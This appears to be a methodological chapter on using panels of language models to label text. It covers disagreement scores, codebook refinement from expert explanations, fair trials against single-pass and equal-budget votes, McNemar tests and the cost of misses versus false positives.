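Disagreement between models may be more useful for deciding which items people should read. He and colleagues, whose simulated experts had settled few disputes correctly, used it this way in their main study. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 tutor remarks using an early version of the experts' codebook, the document that defines each label. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as:

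disagreement = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.25 if they split five to one, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if all six differ.

The researchers then chose 120 disputed remarks that covered many pairs of competing labels. Each of the two experts labelled 60 of them and explained each choice, without seeing the models' labels. The experts spent an average of 2.8 hours on this. A model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. The six original models then labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version of the codebook, and the researchers compared the results with the experts' agreed labels.

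| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model without the experts | 53.1% |
| Refined by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from the 120 explained labels | 64.9% |

The second row shows that disagreement alone did not improve accuracy. A model could detect that the codebook was unclear but could not determine which reading the experts intended. Accuracy also improved little when the experts were asked to edit a model's proposed changes, ranging from 52.0% to 53.7%.

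The 2.8 hours understate the work involved, because the experts had already spent months discussing such remarks. They also explained labels only after two other exercises on the same codebook. An accuracy of 64.9% is still low, even with 30 possible labels.

The method can correct errors that voting or discussion among the models would not. Once an expert has explained that an email must make a claim about a project, the new rule applies to every email, including those that all the models would have flagged. But if the models all make the same mistake on such emails, no disagreement will bring them to the expert's attention. In Kohli's test, when all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. A designer should also send people a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

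### A fair trial

To find out whether a panel is worth using, a researcher first needs human labels that don't depend on the panel's output. At least two people should label the test items before any model does, using the same written definition that the models will receive. If they later find a flaw in the definition, they should relabel every item, not just those on which a model disagreed with them. The researcher should choose prompts, roles and voting rules using a separate set of items.

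The next step is to run four methods on the same test items. All of them should use the same full definition. Otherwise, a gain from a better prompt could be mistaken for a benefit of discussion.

| Method | What comparing it with the full panel shows |
|---|---|
| Single pass | The panel's total effect |
| Vote on the members' first-round labels | The effect of discussion and any judge |
| Vote with the same token budget as the panel | Whether extra samples would have done as well |
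| Full panel | – |

For a panel of three with two rounds, the earlier formula gives an equal-budget vote of about seven samples. Leaving out that vote can change the conclusion, as *PACE* found for many published results. If the panel mixes models, the vote should use the same models, and the researcher should also test the best of them alone.

Suppose a researcher runs this trial on the 1,000 items from the running example. The single pass gives 80 true positives and 90 false positives. Suppose also that both votes give the same labels because the errors repeat. Discussion then removes 45 false positives and adds 9. It also loses 12 true positives and gains 4.

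| First-round vote → final label | Negatives | Positives |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 801 | 68 |
| Wrong → right (corrective) | 45 | 4 |
| Right → wrong (harmful) | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong → wrong | 45 | 16 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The panel ends with 72 true and 54 false flags. Precision rises from 47% to 57%, the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 6%, and recall falls from 80% to 72%. Across all items, corrective revisions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 21. On the positives, however, harmful revisions are three times as common as corrective ones, so the table needs separate columns for positives and negatives.

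### Testing the difference

Because both methods labelled the same items, the researcher should use a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the items that one method got right and the other got wrong. If discussion had no overall effect, either method would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of these items.

On the negatives, 45 items improved and 9 got worse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. On the positives, 4 items improved and 12 got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7.7% of the time. The fall in false positives is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the rise in misses is not.

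The best estimate is that discussion lost 8 of every 100 positives, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from almost none to about 16. The trial had too few positives to measure the loss well, so it doesn't show that discussion was harmless. With 200 positives and the same proportions, 24 would get worse and 8 would improve, and the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance would fall to 0.7%. Researchers who study a rare category therefore need a large sample, and they can't save effort by having people check only the flagged items, because that would hide the misses.

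### Counting the cost of a miss

Discussion leaves 36 fewer false positives but 8 more misses than the single pass, so it is an improvement only if a miss is less than 36 / 8 = 4.5 times as bad as a false positive. A researcher counting emails might accept that tradeoff, but a hospital screening for a serious disease probably would not.

The single pass could also use a stricter threshold and flag less often. With its d′ of 2.12, it would then find 71.5 of the 100 positives at the panel's false-positive rate of 6%. The panel found 72, with a d′ of 2.14, so nearly all of its apparent improvement could have come from a stricter threshold.

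The next table gives the total weight of each method's errors, counting a false positive as 1. The last column uses the best threshold for each weighting, assuming the model's scores follow normal distributions.

| Cost of a miss | Single pass | Panel | Single pass, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 82 | 65 |
| 2 | 130 | 110 | 107 |
| 4.5 | 180 | 180 | 178 |
| 10 | 290 | 334 | 273 |

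The single pass with the best threshold costs less than the panel in every row and needs one model call per item instead of six. A designer could adjust the panel's threshold too, but with a d′ of 2.14 it would do only slightly better than the adjusted single pass.

Real scores may not allow such fine adjustment. If a model gives nearly every flagged email a confidence of 0.9, there are few thresholds to choose from, and a panel might reach a balance of errors that the single pass can't. The trial should test this by asking the single model for a score on every item, setting the threshold on the separate set of labelled items, and comparing the result with the panel's on the test items.
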